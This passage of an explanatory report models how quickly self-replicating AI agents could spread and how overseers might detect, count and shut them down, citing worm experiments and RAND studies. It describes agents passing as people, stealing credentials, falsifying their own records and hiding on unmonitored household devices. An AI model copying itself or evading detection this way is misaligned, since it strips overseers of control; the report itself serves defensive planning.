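If 20% of legitimate requests were signed, the service would investigate about 800 requests for each one it was looking for. At 99.9%, half of the requests it investigated would be ones it was looking for. A missing identifier therefore means almost nothing on the open web, where few agents sign their requests. Inside a company that requires a credential for every agent, a missing identifier could justify an immediate alert.

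The calculation assumes that the service can tell when a request comes from an agent. An agent that passed as a person would not be among the 10,000, and one that used a stolen credential would be among the requests that nobody checks. As identifiers became more common, a missing one would be more suspicious, but self-replicating agents would also have more reason to steal them.

### How far a population grows before anyone acts

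If a population doubles every T days and people take D days to act after they first detect it, the population grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(D/T)

The response delay D starts when someone notices a copy, so the population can grow both before detection and during D.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 day | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2-fold | 128-fold | More than a billion billion-fold |
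| 3 days | 1.3-fold | 5-fold | About a million-fold |
| 7 days | 1.1-fold | 2-fold | About 380-fold |

Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for agents on household devices, so the middle row may be closest to their case. Sixty days is a long delay, but it is close to the nearly eight weeks OpenAI took to start shutting down its tests after staff first saw agents misusing a server.

The time left to act also depends on how large the population is when someone first notices it. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of being noticed on any given day, independently of the others. With 700 copies, the chance that someone notices at least one that day is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%.

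A growing population also risks detection on every earlier day. One copy running for one day is a copy-day, and it takes about 693 copy-days to reach even odds of a first detection. A population that grows smoothly from one copy to N copies, doubling every T days, accumulates (N − 1) × T / ln 2 copy-days. Setting this equal to 693 gives N ≈ 1 + 480/T, the population size at which the odds are even.

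| Doubling time | Copies at even odds of a first detection | Days since the first copy | Copies after a further 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 480 | 9 | 62,000 |
| 3 days | 160 | 22 | 810 |
| 7 days | 70 | 43 | 140 |

Slow growth helps overseers in two ways. Each copy is around for longer before the next doubling, so someone is likely to notice the population while it is smaller. The population then grows less while people decide what to do. If each copy were ten times harder to notice, the population that doubles every three days would reach about 1,600 copies before there was an even chance that someone had noticed it, but that would take only ten days longer.

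These figures depend heavily on the assumption of steady doubling. The worm built by Guan and colleagues instead spread at a roughly constant rate at first, then slowed as it ran out of easy targets, averaging about three new machines a day over the week. At that rate, a seven-day delay would add about 20 copies, whatever the starting population. The network had only 33 machines, so the experiment cannot show how the worm would grow on the internet. Real growth would also have to slow eventually, since the first row of the earlier table requires far more copies than there are computers.

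Copies may not have independent chances of being noticed, which can make them easier or harder to detect than the assumption implies. If all the copies use the same files, a security company that recognises those files may find thousands of copies in an afternoon. If all of them run on TV boxes that nobody monitors, the chance of noticing a copy may be close to zero, and 70,000 copies could be almost as hard to detect as 700. The chance could also change as the agents become more careful or take on riskier work.

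People may also notice that something is wrong without recognising what it is. Someone with a slow TV box may restart it or throw it away, which counts as a detection in the formula but leads to no response. In a RAND crisis exercise, participants acting as senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack and were told about a week later, in the game's time, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists attribution among the main needs that emerged, because the international response depended on it. If the agents had doubled daily, there would have been 128 times as many by the time the officials learned the cause.

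### From one copy to all of them

The first copy that investigators find may give them the information they need to find others, such as file fingerprints and the addresses it contacted. It is unlikely to have a complete list of copies, since it may only have records of the machine it came from and the copies it started. Even those records may be false, since the agent controls them.

Investigators could estimate the total from the overlap between two independent searches, as with the lists of agents discussed earlier. Inspecting devices at random for one of the searches would be difficult here, because no single company has access to all the devices in people's homes.

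An incomplete search may only delay a population's recovery. Suppose a population has 10,000 copies and a coordinated operation removes 99% of them. The remaining 100 need between six and seven doublings to recover. That would take about a week if they double daily, 20 days if they double every three days and 46 days if they double weekly. The operation would still be worthwhile, especially if people used the time to repair the weaknesses the agents had exploited.

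A population of self-replicating agents shrinks only if overseers remove more than half of it in each doubling time. If the population doubled weekly, removing 60% at the end of each week would leave 80% of the previous week's total, while removing 40% would leave 120%. If it doubled daily, overseers would have to remove more than half of it every day.

### Options for shutting a population down

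The most practical option depends on where the agents' model runs. If the copies all call a commercial model, the vendor can block the accounts. If they run an open-weight model on rented servers, each provider has to close the accounts it finds. If they run on hacked household devices, the owners or manufacturers have to remove the software and fix the vulnerability that let it in, or a neighbouring copy may reinfect the devices.

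The worm by Guan and colleagues had a partial weak point, because its copies on small devices depended on machines with graphics processors. Disconnecting those machines would disable the copies too. This tactic would work best early on, before the worm had spread to many other machines with graphics processors that the copies could use instead. Zhou and Freeman expect agents on household devices to have no central point that anyone could switch off.

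Experts disagree about how close this is. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that we are rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. A cybersecurity expert quoted by Live Science considers this currently infeasible for the most powerful models because they need too much hardware. These views are compatible if they concern different models. Agents running on home computers would be the hardest to remove, but they are currently small and unreliable, and the most capable agents need equipment that its owners can locate and switch off.

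*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, considers three responses to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat: the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools for fighting the rogue system. A single government could in principle attempt any of them at short notice.

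Each option would do harm or leave copies behind. An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics indiscriminately, including those in hospitals and power stations. If the internet were shut down, copies with their own weights could keep running and might continue to spread on local networks, while the people trying to remove them would have trouble coordinating. 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI* calls the third option a "killer hunter". Such a program would have to enter many of the same machines as its target, and a mistake could cause a second outbreak. Guan and colleagues suggest a safer use of similar technology, adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. An organisation could run the adapted worm on its own network with permission.

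Most of the useful work therefore comes before an outbreak. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into isolated parts and making every machine verify whoever contacts it, which would slow a worm's growth. If the doubling time rose from three days to seven, the worm would grow twofold instead of fivefold during a seven-day response. Changing the default passwords on household devices and switching on the sandbox in agent software would also slow growth, and neither requires detecting an agent first.

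Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale that rises from isolated incidents, through widespread ones with measurable harm, to a breakdown of control with few options for containment. This scale is helpful for slow problems, but a population that doubles daily could pass through several levels in the time it takes to confirm one. For self-replicating agents, it would make more sense to base the threshold on the growth rate and to treat one confirmed copy on a stranger's machine as an emergency.

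Compute providers, AI vendors and internet providers could also agree in advance who may suspend an account or disconnect a device, on what evidence and for how long. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and practise their escalation procedures regularly. A wrongly suspended customer would need a quick way to appeal.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect and preparing for a world in which self-replicating agents are "here to stay". Overseers would then need to run regular searches and repairs indefinitely to keep the population small, much as security teams already do with older worms that keep coming back.
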